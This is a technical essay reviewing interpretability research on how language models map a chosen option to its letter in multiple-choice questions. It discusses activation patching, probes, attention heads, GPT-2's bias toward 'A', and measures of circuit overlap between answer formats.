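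The correct letter heads need only a few dimensions to tell the four letters apart. The team used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept only three directions for each head. These captured 65–80% of the variation in the queries and keys, yet patching in attention computed from them worked as well as patching in attention computed from the full vectors. The keys for A, B, C and D formed tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and three dimensions is the minimum needed to place four points at equal distances from each other. The queries were less cleanly separated, which might reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

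The code could stand for the letters themselves or for their order in the list ("first item, second item"). Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with other separators or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, attention computed from the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the model's performance, measured by its prediction error. The keys and queries for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter. So the code partly represents an item's position in the list and partly depends on the familiar letters.

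With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and in informal checks the correct letter heads put almost no attention on the numbers. The account also leaves some results with the usual letter labels unexplained. For example, when B was the right answer, patching in almost any of the 45 components by itself lowered B's logit. The team could not explain why, though backup components may be distorting the result.

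### A patching example

Chinchilla is a closed model, so other researchers could not check these results on it. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied the same step in three open models: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used MMLU, HellaSwag and a colour-copying task of their own, with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" followed by four lettered colours. Every model they tested could name the right colour 100% of the time when answering with the word, so a wrong letter shows a failure to handle the multiple-choice format.

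Patching works as follows on this example in Olmo, which has 32 layers.

1. The researcher runs the question with the options A yellow, B grey, C blue and D pink. The model answers A.
2. The researcher runs it again with yellow moved to B and grey to A. The model answers B. The researcher saves the vector at the last token after every layer of this run.
3. The researcher repeats the first run but, after layer 10, replaces the last token's vector with the saved one from the same layer. The model still answers A.
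4. The researcher does the same after layer 24. The model now answers B, although B is grey in this prompt.

Yellow is the right answer in both prompts, so the patch cannot have worked by copying the colour. If the vector at layer 24 had held "yellow", and later layers had looked up its letter, they would have found it at A. The vector must already hold something like "B" or "the second option". For the same reason, the lack of any effect at layer 10 doesn't show that the last token held nothing useful there. Both runs might have had "yellow" in that vector, in which case swapping them would change nothing. This design can detect the output mapping, but not any answer content that the two runs share.

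Replacing the whole vector also brings in everything that earlier layers had written to it. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore patched the outputs of attention and MLPs separately on HellaSwag, and found that attention in layer 24 accounted for most of the effect, largely through a single head. Layers 22 and 23 had small effects. The other two models also relied on a few middle layers, though not the same ones.

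The letter shows up in the logit lens only a little later. In Olmo, the right letter's score rises most at layers 26 and 29. The MLPs raise the scores of all four letters about equally, while the attention heads separate the right one from the rest. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contribute noticeably to any letter's score. This matches the small set of heads in Chinchilla. It makes sense that attention separates the letters, because the letter has to come from another position in the prompt.

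### Unusual letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X. On these prompts, the logit lens showed that Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not among the options, and then switched abruptly to the right symbol, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Patching gave a consistent result in Olmo, where a vector from a Q/Z/R/X run made the model output the new symbol only from layer 29 onwards, five layers later than with ordinary letters. When the options were numbered 1 to 4, the models did not first give probability to A, B, C and D.

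Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between a lettered prompt and a numbered one that had the correct option in the same place, so only the symbol differed. Layer 29 was again the important one. They suggest that layer 24 supplies the position of the correct option and layer 29 supplies the symbol at that position. In the corn example, the vector at layer 24 would then represent "the second option" rather than "B".

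If models work this way, a model can select the right option and still answer a lettered question incorrectly when the labels are unfamiliar, because it still favours the usual letters at its final layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why some models struggle with unusual formats. They analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so they did not observe such a failure.

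### The position first, then the letter

*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating concepts inside a network, tests whether a model finds the position of the right option, called the ordering ID, and then looks up its letter. In most patching experiments the position and the letter change together, so the results cannot show which of them a vector holds. To separate the two, *MIB* pairs prompts that differ in both position and letter.

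Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give a good example of such a pair of prompts. The base prompt, which receives the patch, is a question about the colour of coconuts with options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the correct answer is C. The source prompt's options are labelled K, B, Q and D, and its correct answer is the fourth, D. The model's answer after the patch depends on what the patched activation represents.

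| What the patch carries over | Answer to the coconut question |
|---|---|
| Neither position nor letter | C, as before |
| The position, "fourth" | A, the fourth label in the coconut prompt |
| The letter | D, which is not a label in the coconut prompt |

A whole vector can contain both, so Mueller and colleagues also looked for a smaller part of it that holds only one. In their most successful method, training finds a few directions in the vector such that exchanging the components along them has the expected effect. If P is the projection onto those directions and I is the identity matrix, the patched vector is

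h = P·h_source + (I − P)·h_base

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, exchanging the position at each model's best layer gave the expected answer in 88% of cases in Gemma 2 and 84% in Llama 3.1. Exchanging the letter worked in 94% and 99%. Averaged over all layers, the success rates were 76% and 74% for position and 88% in both models for the letter. Patching whole vectors also worked at some layers but did poorly on average, because this moved the position and the letter together.

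These numbers support the account, but the search was trained to find directions that produce this result, so the model may not normally use them. Lieberum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and avoided that risk by taking the directions of greatest variation and interpreting them only afterwards. Their method could instead have missed an important direction, so it is reassuring that both methods found something like a position code.

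Mueller and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Muratore and Mathis trained their directions to transfer whatever answer the model gave, rather than the official answer. On science questions, these directions predicted the model's answers after a patch, including its wrong answers, better than directions trained on the official answers did. This is weak evidence that the same lookup operates when the model is wrong. In those cases, the lookup would return the correct letter for a badly chosen option, and the error would come from an earlier step.

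Position may not be enough for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines a related task, in which a model must recall which items in a text belong together, such as objects and the boxes that contain them. Earlier studies of groups of seven had found a position code for this task, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly, and *Mixing Mechanisms* proposes two further mechanisms that work alongside it. Multiple-choice questions rarely have more than five options, so position alone may be enough for them.

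### Heads that choose better than the model

If choosing an option and finding its letter are separate steps, a model could choose well and still output the wrong letter. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for such cases in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They studied heads in the middle layers that attend from the last token to the line break after the correct option, which they call select-and-copy heads. For each head they scored option i by

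score(i) = q_last · k_i

where q_last is the query at the last token and k_i is the key at the line break after option i. They left out the adjustment that models normally make for the distance between tokens, so that the score reflects content and not place in the list. The option with the highest score is the head's choice. On a question about which singer appeared in the film *A League of Their Own*, for example, one head in Llama 3.1 8B attended strongly to the line break after "Madonna".

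Tulchinskii and colleagues picked the best attention head for each dataset using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, without worked examples in the prompt, the best head's accuracy on MMLU was 62.5%, compared with 59.1% for the model's own output. The gap was much larger on HellaSwag, at 64.0% against 39.2%. This helps explain why the models Lee and colleagues tested did so much worse on HellaSwag with letters than with cloze scoring. At least in Llama, much of the information missing from the letter answers is present inside the model when it produces them.

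The largest gap came from Llama 3.1 70B on a dialogue benchmark, where the model scored 18.9% and its best head 68.7%. Part of this gap may come from the prompts' two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", rather than from trouble finding the right letter. These options were never correct, and the model scored below the 25% it would get by guessing among the four real ones. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between head and model on several datasets, as one would expect if the models had trouble mainly with the format.

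Still, a correct choice by the best head doesn't establish that the model "knew" the answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues selected that head for its accuracy from hundreds of heads, the rest of which may have favoured other options, and the model's output combines them all. The best head's advantage over the full model also disappeared in some strong models. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 75.3% and its best head 74.5%. Ablation gives firmer evidence that the models use these heads. Zeroing the output of all the select-and-copy heads reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy almost to chance. But this removed every head whose choices beat chance, so it doesn't show what any particular head does.

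The select-and-copy heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads, because they attend to the end of an option rather than its letter. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the letter worked as well in some models, but not consistently.

### GPT-2's preference for A

A model can also output the wrong letter because it is biased toward one letter regardless of the question. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, studied an extreme case in the four sizes of GPT-2. They used only questions to which A was the wrong answer. GPT-2 Large chose A for 97.6–100% of them, depending on the dataset, and GPT-2 Small for 32–63%. In one dataset, the task is to choose which of two people's names should end a sentence. GPT-2 usually gets this right when it completes the sentence directly. When the names were lettered options, with the correct one always at B, GPT-2 Large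 chose A every time.

Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each component at the last token and traced the preference for "A" mainly to MLPs in late layers. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights, and a few of these vectors strongly promote "A". In GPT-2 Large, one vector in layer 34 promoted "A" on every dataset. Some attention heads added to the effect by attending more to "A" in the prompt than to the correct letter. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but too weakly to overcome the preference for "A" from earlier layers.

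These vectors promote words that often begin a sentence or phrase, such as "The", "This", "There" and "It" in GPT-2 Small and "an", "another" and "some" in GPT-2 Medium. The preference for "A" may therefore arise because GPT-2 treats the prompt as ordinary text and follows "Answer:" with the English article "A" instead of choosing an option's label. Consistent with this, the preference persisted when Li and Gao filled the questions with random characters or words, especially in the two larger models.

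Li and Gao also removed the preference by editing a single vector v:

v_new = v − W[A] + 8·W[correct letter]

Here W[A] is the unembedding vector for the token "A". After this edit, GPT-2 Small scored 100% on a set of difficult science questions. The edit appears to supply the answers by adding the direction of the correct letter for each question. The score can't be a sign of hidden knowledge in such a small model. The experiment still shows that one vector added late in the network is enough to control the letter, whatever the rest of the network has computed.

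Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a reason why such small edits can be so effective. They tracked Olmo 7B during training and found that the base model learned to answer the colour questions by letter between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, when its accuracy rose from near chance to near 100%. At first the right letter scored only slightly higher than the others, and the gap kept growing long afterwards. While the gap is small, a modest preference for "A" may be enough to make a model answer wrongly, even if it would otherwise rank the right letter first.

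### The same layers for different questions

Olmo acquired this skill while it was still doing badly on HellaSwag and MMLU, which suggests that the output mapping is largely separate from a model's knowledge of a subject. Results from fully trained models also suggest this. Olmo 7B Instruct is far better at copying colours than at answering MMLU questions, but when it answers correctly, mostly the same layers produce the letter on both tasks. Lieberum and colleagues report that largely the same heads in Chinchilla produced the letter on MMLU and on the questions about matching words.

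This is good evidence for a distinct stage that finds the letter for whichever option earlier processing has favoured. When the prompt has just said that corn is yellow, the model doesn't need to recall the colour of corn. A layer that does the same job for that question and for one about sociology is therefore probably not where the model retrieves its knowledge of sociology. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately left the retrieval of knowledge to later work.

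These experiments cannot distinguish between shared retrieval, separate retrieval and format-dependent access, because all three allow for a final stage that produces letters and differ on what happens before it. Most of the interventions also took place at the last token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, point out that this can miss a choice the model has already made at earlier tokens, while reading the options.

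## When a model chooses between the options

When the question comes before the options, a model can compare each option with the question as it reads. Researchers have to examine the option tokens to find a choice made that early.

### Signals at the end of each option

Wong and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The model can get the colour only from the prompt, because the question says "this object" instead of naming a real thing such as corn.

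Every option in these prompts ends with a line break, and the vector there can summarise the whole option. Wong and colleagues trained a linear probe on these vectors to predict whether the model would choose the option it had just read. On new ARC-Easy questions, the probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed accurate to the end of the network. Without further training, it also identified the right colour every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen.

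The signal is common to both kinds of question, so it isn't specific to science. It probably reflects how well an option fits the question, however the model worked that out. It doesn't show whether or how the model retrieved scientific knowledge.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the model combines its judgements of the four options into one record of the winner. They trained a four-output "winner probe" on the line break after the last option and on the tokens of "Answer: (". The probe could identify the winner in the middle layers at the line break, but at the answer tokens it did poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

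Wong and colleagues tested whether the winner probe detected the position or the letter by shuffling the letters, for example to C, A, D, B, while keeping the options in the same order. They ran the probe on these prompts without retraining it.

| Where the winner probe reads | Does it find the winner's position? | Does it find the winner's new letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Yes, in middle layers | No, in any layer |
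| "Answer: (" | Not in late layers | Yes, in late layers |

This suggests that the model picks an option first and looks up its letter near the end, which fits the position code that other researchers found at the last token. Wong and colleagues describe the early stage as a choice made in "content space", but the order of the options never changed in their test and the probe has only four outputs. The probe therefore detects something like an option's position ("second option") rather than its content ("grey").

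### Patching the correctness signal

Wong and colleagues patched these signals to test whether the models use them. Suppose the object is white and the clean prompt offers A white, B grey, C black and D brown, so the answer is A. They compared this prompt with two kinds of corrupted prompt. One kind swaps white and grey, while the other leaves the colours in place and swaps the labels A and B. White becomes option B in both, and faithfulness measures how far a patch restores the logit of "A".

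The patch changes the vector r at a line break only along the probe's direction w, which has length 1:

r_patched = r_corrupt + (w·r_clean − w·r_corrupt) w

This intervention gives the line its correctness score from the clean run and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Wong and colleagues applied it to the two swapped options, matching lines between the runs in two ways. Matching by content gives white's line the score white had in the clean run. Matching by letter gives line A the score line A had in the clean run, although it now contains grey. They also tried replacing the whole vector.

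| Patch | Llama, letters moved | Llama, contents moved | Qwen, letters moved | Qwen, contents moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, matched by letter | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| One direction, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| Whole vector, matched by letter | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Whole vector, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |

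Wong and colleagues conclude that the correctness direction is tied to the letter, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the model chooses by content and deals with letters later. But the experiment's design explains the near-zero result more simply. White is the right answer in both runs, so matching by content replaces the high score on its line with another high score.

Matching by letter gives grey, now labelled A, the high score that white had, and gives white a low one, so a model that uses these scores will choose grey and answer "A". A signal attached only to an option's content, not to its letter, would therefore produce much the same pattern. It would not obviously produce Llama's −0.281, though the score may also depend on an option's place in the list.

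On this reading, the experiment provides little evidence about letters but good causal evidence that the models use the signal. Changing one number at each of two line breaks, well before the answer, restores 75–87% of the effect in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen.

When only the letters move, the clean and corrupted vectors for white differ in little except the label, yet swapping the whole vector brings back "A" almost completely in Llama. The line break must therefore also carry the letter of its own option, in a form that later layers use. Llama's whole-vector score of 0.178 is harder to explain, because the vector includes the direction that scores 0.747 by itself. Wong and colleagues suggest that the rest of the vector clashes with the surrounding text.

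### A winner that can be read but not moved

By contrast, when Wong and colleagues patched the few directions that the winner probe reads, the effect on the answer was negligible at the line break after the last option. It rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the letter. The models thus contain a readable record of the winner that doesn't seem to control their output.

The experiment's design also guaranteed part of this result. When only the letters move, the winner's position is the same in both runs. The probe reads position at that line break, so the patch replaces the record with an identical one. The result is informative only when the contents move, and in that case the patch should have pointed the model to a different line but didn't.

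One possible reason is that later attention heads read the scores at the individual options, which the patch left untouched. The record at the end of the list would then be a by-product or one of several copies. Another possible reason is that the model uses directions that the probe missed. Wong and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of patch too closely, because they change different numbers of dimensions. Still, the first explanation fits the rest of their data better, since editing the individual options did change the answer. The models evaluate the options early, but the evidence that they choose one early is weak.

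*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of written reasoning, reached a similar conclusion about Qwen3-8B. In one setting, a probe could decode the final answer before the model had written down any option, but this did not show when the model had committed to that answer.

Research on a larger model also supports the idea that each option carries a usable signal. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split its activations into "features", directions that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. One prompt asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. "Correct answer" features were active on the 1945 option, and a small group of attention heads used them to attend to it. Weakening these features on 1945 and adding them to another year changed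 the model's answer to the other year's letter.

The model can also answer incorrectly when the signal points to the right option. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that putting a statement of harmful intent before 129 two-option questions cut the same model's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. The correct-answer feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases.

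### Questions that come after the options

The LessWrong forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such a signal can't fully explain how a model chooses. Suppose a prompt asks which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors. If the first option is "rock", the model can't determine whether it is correct when it reads it, because that depends on the second option. When the question comes after the options, the model can't evaluate any of them as it reads them, because it hasn't yet read the question.

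The rock-paper-scissors argument rules out only a signal that works for every question. A signal could still work for most, because most exam questions have an answer that doesn't depend on the other options. Even in rock-paper-scissors, both hands are in the model's context by the time it processes the second option, so it could store the result there.

The author also tested Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with both orders. It answered 98.6% of ARC-Easy questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first. For each order, the author ranked the attention heads by how much they directly contributed to the correct letter and kept the top heads that together supplied at least 80% of the total. The two lists were nearly identical, and the top heads were ranked the same in both. The same was true of two smaller Llama models, one tested on matching definitions to words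 and the other on finding a given word among the options.

If the model relied on correctness signals whenever it could, one might expect different heads to matter when it couldn't. But these lists cover only the heads that write directly to the output. The author says they give an incomplete picture, and the same heads could appear in a circuit that used correctness signals earlier. The choice of models and tasks also makes the two orders more likely to look similar. The author analysed only model-task pairs with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, and order could matter far more in the pairs left out. On one task, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% with the question first to 55.2% with the options first.

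Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied what happens inside a model before it answers. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to name the fruit. It got 99.32% right whether the question came before or after the list, so its accuracy did not reveal any effect of the order.

When the question came last, the model relied on 79 "filter heads", fewer than 2% of its attention heads. These attend from the end of the prompt to the item that meets the criterion, and their query vectors encode the criterion. When the team copied the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle, the model named the fruit in the new list in 86% of cases. Disabling the filter heads cut accuracy to 22.5% on questions the model had answered correctly, while disabling the same number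 of randomly chosen heads left it at 99.6%.

With the question first, copying the queries almost never worked. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was judging each item as it read the list and storing the result in that item's vectors. To test this, they replaced every item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text, which removes any stored result. Accuracy after the replacement was 46.09% with the question first and 96.06% with the question last. Since the replacement did little harm when the question came last, the information lost in the other order must have come from reading the items after the question.

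They then put a mark on the wrong item by taking its vectors from a prompt whose question it did answer, and the other items' vectors from prompts whose questions those items didn't answer. When the question came first, the model tended to choose the marked item regardless of the current question, but the marks made almost no difference when the question came last.

The model also uses both mechanisms at the same time. When the team copied queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts, the queries still selected the right kind of item in 39.8% of cases. The model got almost half the questions right without its marks. So the earlier steps could still differ a lot between the two orders, even though the LessWrong post found that nearly the same heads write the letter in both. In most of these tests, though, the model had to give the item itself, and the marks may matter less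 when it has to give a letter.

In reading comprehension, accuracy can depend heavily on what the model computes at the options. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.26% with the passage at the start of the prompt and 54.54% with it at the end, where the options can't attend to it. Blocking attention from the options to the passage in the better order cut accuracy to 42.46%. This is well below the accuracy for the worse order, so the intervention itself probably caused some of the drop.

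The reverse experiment is less open to that objection. Ok and Lee took the options' vectors from runs with the passage first and inserted them into runs with the passage last, in roughly the second half of the layers. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, about 40% of the gap. The last token could attend to the passage in both cases, but this evidently did not make up for the model having processed the options without the passage. The answers were in the passage, so the experiment tested how the model compares options with evidence, not how it recalls facts from its weights.

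### Recalling an answer or scoring the options

A correctness signal on "1945" could come from recalling the year and then matching it to the option, or from scoring each option against the question. Either process would leave the same signal at the end of the option and could use the same attention heads to find the option's letter.

Prompts that put the question after the options show that models can choose an option without first recalling the answer. One of Sen Sharma and colleagues' prompts lists Ronaldinho, Brad Pitt, Jet Li and Ken Watanabe, then asks who is from China. Copying the filter heads' queries between prompts about nationality worked in 50.4% of cases, and in 62.5% when the prompt began by telling the model to recall these people's nationalities. The heads seem to work better when the model has already retrieved each person's nationality at the name, before it reaches the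 question.

Option scoring can therefore depend on stored facts as much as recall does, but it may retrieve them in the opposite direction. To complete "Three ex-members of Friends Again started Love and Money with the bassist", a model has to get from the band to Bobby Paterson. In multiple choice, it can start from the name "Bobby Paterson" and retrieve the band. If a model stores these two directions separately, the formats may draw on different associations even when they seem to test the same fact. But both formats may still rely on the same early step, in which MLPs add stored attributes to a name.

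Calderon and colleagues found reverse questions harder than direct ones in open form but no harder in multiple choice. If the model can start from the options, it can retrieve the fact in the direction it learned, which would explain this result. If it had to recall the answer before looking for it in the list, reverse questions should be harder in multiple choice too. Another possible explanation is that the model's recall is too weak to produce the answer but strong enough to recognise it.

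Kamath and colleagues looked for recall followed by matching in a simpler case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and expected it to work out the banana's colour first, then compare it with "yellow". They found no clear sign of this. Some attention heads responded when the colour matched the fruit, and others when it did not. Changing the input to these heads so that "yellow" resembled "red" changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check "18+5=23", again without clear evidence that the model had computed the sum.

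This supports scoring, but the evidence comes from only a few examples, and the method can miss steps. For the question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues traced the correct-answer features partly to features for the end of the war and for 1945 in that context. They couldn't trace them further because their features left too much of the activation unexplained. The unexplained part could include an earlier step where the model recalls the year.

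There is also evidence that models often have the right answer partly available without seeing any options. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models open questions with a limited set of answers, such as countries or sports. For each answer, Rana averaged a model's activations over all the questions to which the model had given that answer. Rana then ranked the possible answers by how close their averages were to the activation for a new question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer the model gave ranked first for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15.

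Rana then looked at questions the models got wrong. In the three larger models, 52–60% of these were near misses, meaning the model chose the right option in at least three of four orderings when the same question was multiple choice. At the layer where answers became readable, the right answer typically ranked first or second for near misses and fourth to eighth for the other errors.

A list of options may therefore help the model choose a correct answer that was a close second, especially if the list leaves out the wrong answer the model would have given. This makes it plausible that, for many questions, the model recalls first and then matches what it recalled to the options. But Rana measured these activations only in open questions, at the end of the prompt. In a lettered prompt, the options come before that point, and the model may never go through the same recall.

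The more direct test is to look for the answer at the end of the question, before any options. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) came closest to this in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, using maths questions and six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. A probe on the activation at the end of the question identified which of 23 misconceptions lay behind one of the wrong options in 40–45% of cases, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common misconception. Accuracy was hardly higher, at 41–47%, when the probe was given an activation from after the wrong option.

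The models may thus encode likely mistakes in advance, but the probe could also have picked up the type of question, since similar questions lead to similar errors. A second probe, used to predict the letter of the correct option from the question alone, did little better than chance, at 26–29%. This result doesn't show whether the models had already recalled the answer, because the question alone doesn't determine which letter the answer will have.

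A probe for the answer's content would be more informative and wouldn't need a special prompt. As long as the preceding text is the same, the activations at the end of "In what year did World War II end?" are the same whether or not options follow. So if a probe can read 1945 there in the open question, it can also do so in the lettered version.

Showing that the model uses the recalled year would be harder. Replacing the whole activation with one from a question about World War I might move the correctness signal from 1945 to 1918, but that could be because the model is now scoring the options against a different question. The patch would have to change the recalled year without changing the question.

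## Comparing the components that different formats use

Changing a recalled year inside a model without changing the question is hard, so several teams have used a simpler method. They find the components that matter when a model answers in each of two formats, then count how many the formats share. If both formats use the same retrieval process, the components that retrieve the fact should matter in both.

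### Two measures and two baselines

Suppose the circuit for a sentence completion has 40 components, the circuit for the matching open question has 60, and 25 components belong to both. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in at least one circuit:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 25 / (40 + 60 − 25) = 0.33

Containment divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead:

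containment = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|) = 25 / 40 = 0.625

Containment doesn't count the extra components in the larger circuit. If all 40 components of the smaller circuit were among the 60 in the larger one, containment would be 1 but IoU would be only 0.67.

Both numbers need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Random selections of 40 and 60 from 1,000 components would share 40 × 60 / 1,000 = 2.4 on average, so an overlap of 25 is about ten times chance. In a model with only 100 components, random selections would share 24 on average, so an overlap of 25 would be close to chance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes this comparison for circuits found with different random seeds. On one task, their connections had an IoU of 0.53, which is 205 times the value for random subsets of the same sizes.

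A more useful baseline than chance would be the overlap between two circuits found using the same format, because the search itself is unstable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a common search method finds noticeably different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends measuring this instability by repeating the search and reporting the overlap between the results. If two searches within one format overlap by only 0.40, then an overlap of 0.33 between formats is close to the highest that could be expected.

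*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides the right kind of control by comparing circuits found twice on the same kind of input with circuits found on different kinds. In five small Pythia models, the overlap between attention components (IoU) was only 0.014–0.042 higher when the kind of input stayed the same. Most of the disagreement between circuits therefore did not come from the change of input.

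### Short and long answers

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared the components that models use to answer short and long factual questions. They first gave 16 models 3,000 short questions, such as when the First Punic War took place, and 600 long ones that each combined five short questions on one topic. Nearly all the models did better on the short questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

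They then examined four Qwen models with roughly one to four billion parameters. For each model they chose 30 facts that it got right in both formats and 30 that it got right in only one, which made 240 pairs of answers. They set the output of each attention head and each MLP to zero in turn and measured how far this lowered the logit of an answer token t:

importance(c, t) = (logit of t − logit of t without c) / logit of t

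The researchers added components to a set, starting with the most important, until the set recovered at least 90% of the original logit. Most answers have several tokens, so they compared the set for each token in the short answer with the set for each token in the matching part of the long answer. They then averaged the results over the best pairing of tokens.

| | Right in both formats | Right in one format |
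|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Containment | 0.552 | 0.499 |

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that consistent answers use overlapping pathways and that inconsistent ones activate different mechanisms. But differences in the wording of the answers could also explain the lower overlap. A model that is right in both formats usually gives the same key words in both answers, while one that is right only in the short format may write "241 BCE" there and another year in the long answer. For the format in which the model failed, the importance scores must be computed for either a different answer or a correct answer that the model didn't give. Either would lower the overlap even if the model retrieved the fact in the same way. Researchers could estimate this effect by measuring the overlap between two short questions with different answers, since the format would be the same.

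The same problem affects their second result. They trained a classifier on six measures of similarity between the component sets and importance scores to predict whether the model was right in both formats or in only one. They report an accuracy of 78% in the abstract and conclusion but 76% in the detailed results, a difference of about five pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier needs both answers to make a prediction, and comparing the two texts directly would reveal most of the inconsistencies. The classifier may be detecting differences in wording.

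It's hard to say whether an IoU of 0.316 for consistent facts is low enough to suggest separate retrieval, because Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report neither a random baseline nor the overlap between two wordings of the same short question. Random selection would give an IoU of 0.33 if each set held half of the model's components, but only 0.05 if each held a tenth.

Their other measures suggest more similarity. The importance rankings of all the attention heads for short and long answers had a correlation of about 0.91, and those of the MLPs about 0.78. Similar rankings can still produce different sets, because many components near the cut-off have almost the same score. But the correlation may be high because zeroing also identifies heads that the model needs for any text. The rankings for two unrelated facts in the same format might correlate almost as well.

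### One fact in several wordings

Rewording a prompt can change which components a model uses, even when the format stays the same. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied "knowledge neurons", single MLP units that strongly affect the probability of the right answer. They gave GPT-2 and two Llama models several completion prompts for each fact and found the neurons for each prompt separately. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one wording, divided by the number found for at least one.

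In Llama 3 8B, three search methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. Inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03, and even the "consistent" facts averaged only 0.16–0.19. For instance, two prompts about Suleiman I's position as shah activated similar neurons, while two about Christoph Ahlhaus's position as mayor activated different ones.

Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the success score was 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Zeroing the neurons found for any of the wordings raised the score on other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text).

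They also found that weakening certain attention scores made the neurons for the current wording less active but hardly affected the neurons for other wordings. They conclude that these neurons are tied to a query rather than a fact, and that attention selects the appropriate ones. They call this "query localization".

Low overlap between formats can come from wording alone. Separate retrieval predicts that an erasure can work for one prompt and not another, but all these prompts were sentence completions with the same answer, so the model would have to be retrieving the fact separately for each wording rather than each format. The erasure also failed about two-thirds of the time on the original wording, so the neurons were at most part of what the model relied on. Other components could have supplied the answer for the other wordings.

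Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, question whether such neurons store facts at all. They applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. The search narrowed grammar down to a few neurons about as well as it did facts, with one neuron that mattered for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which isn't plural but occurs more often with plural nouns. These interventions changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

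Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, which edits a fact by changing an MLP's weights. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

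That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model may store each direction of a fact separately, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest that an edit may override a fact without modifying the part of the model that stores it. But the critique matters for measures of overlap. If a neuron's function is to make "Ottawa" more likely after certain words, two prompts may share it because they require the same output, and a question with lettered options may not use it because the required output is "B". The overlap would then reflect the output mapping more than retrieval.

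### A known circuit with changed prompts

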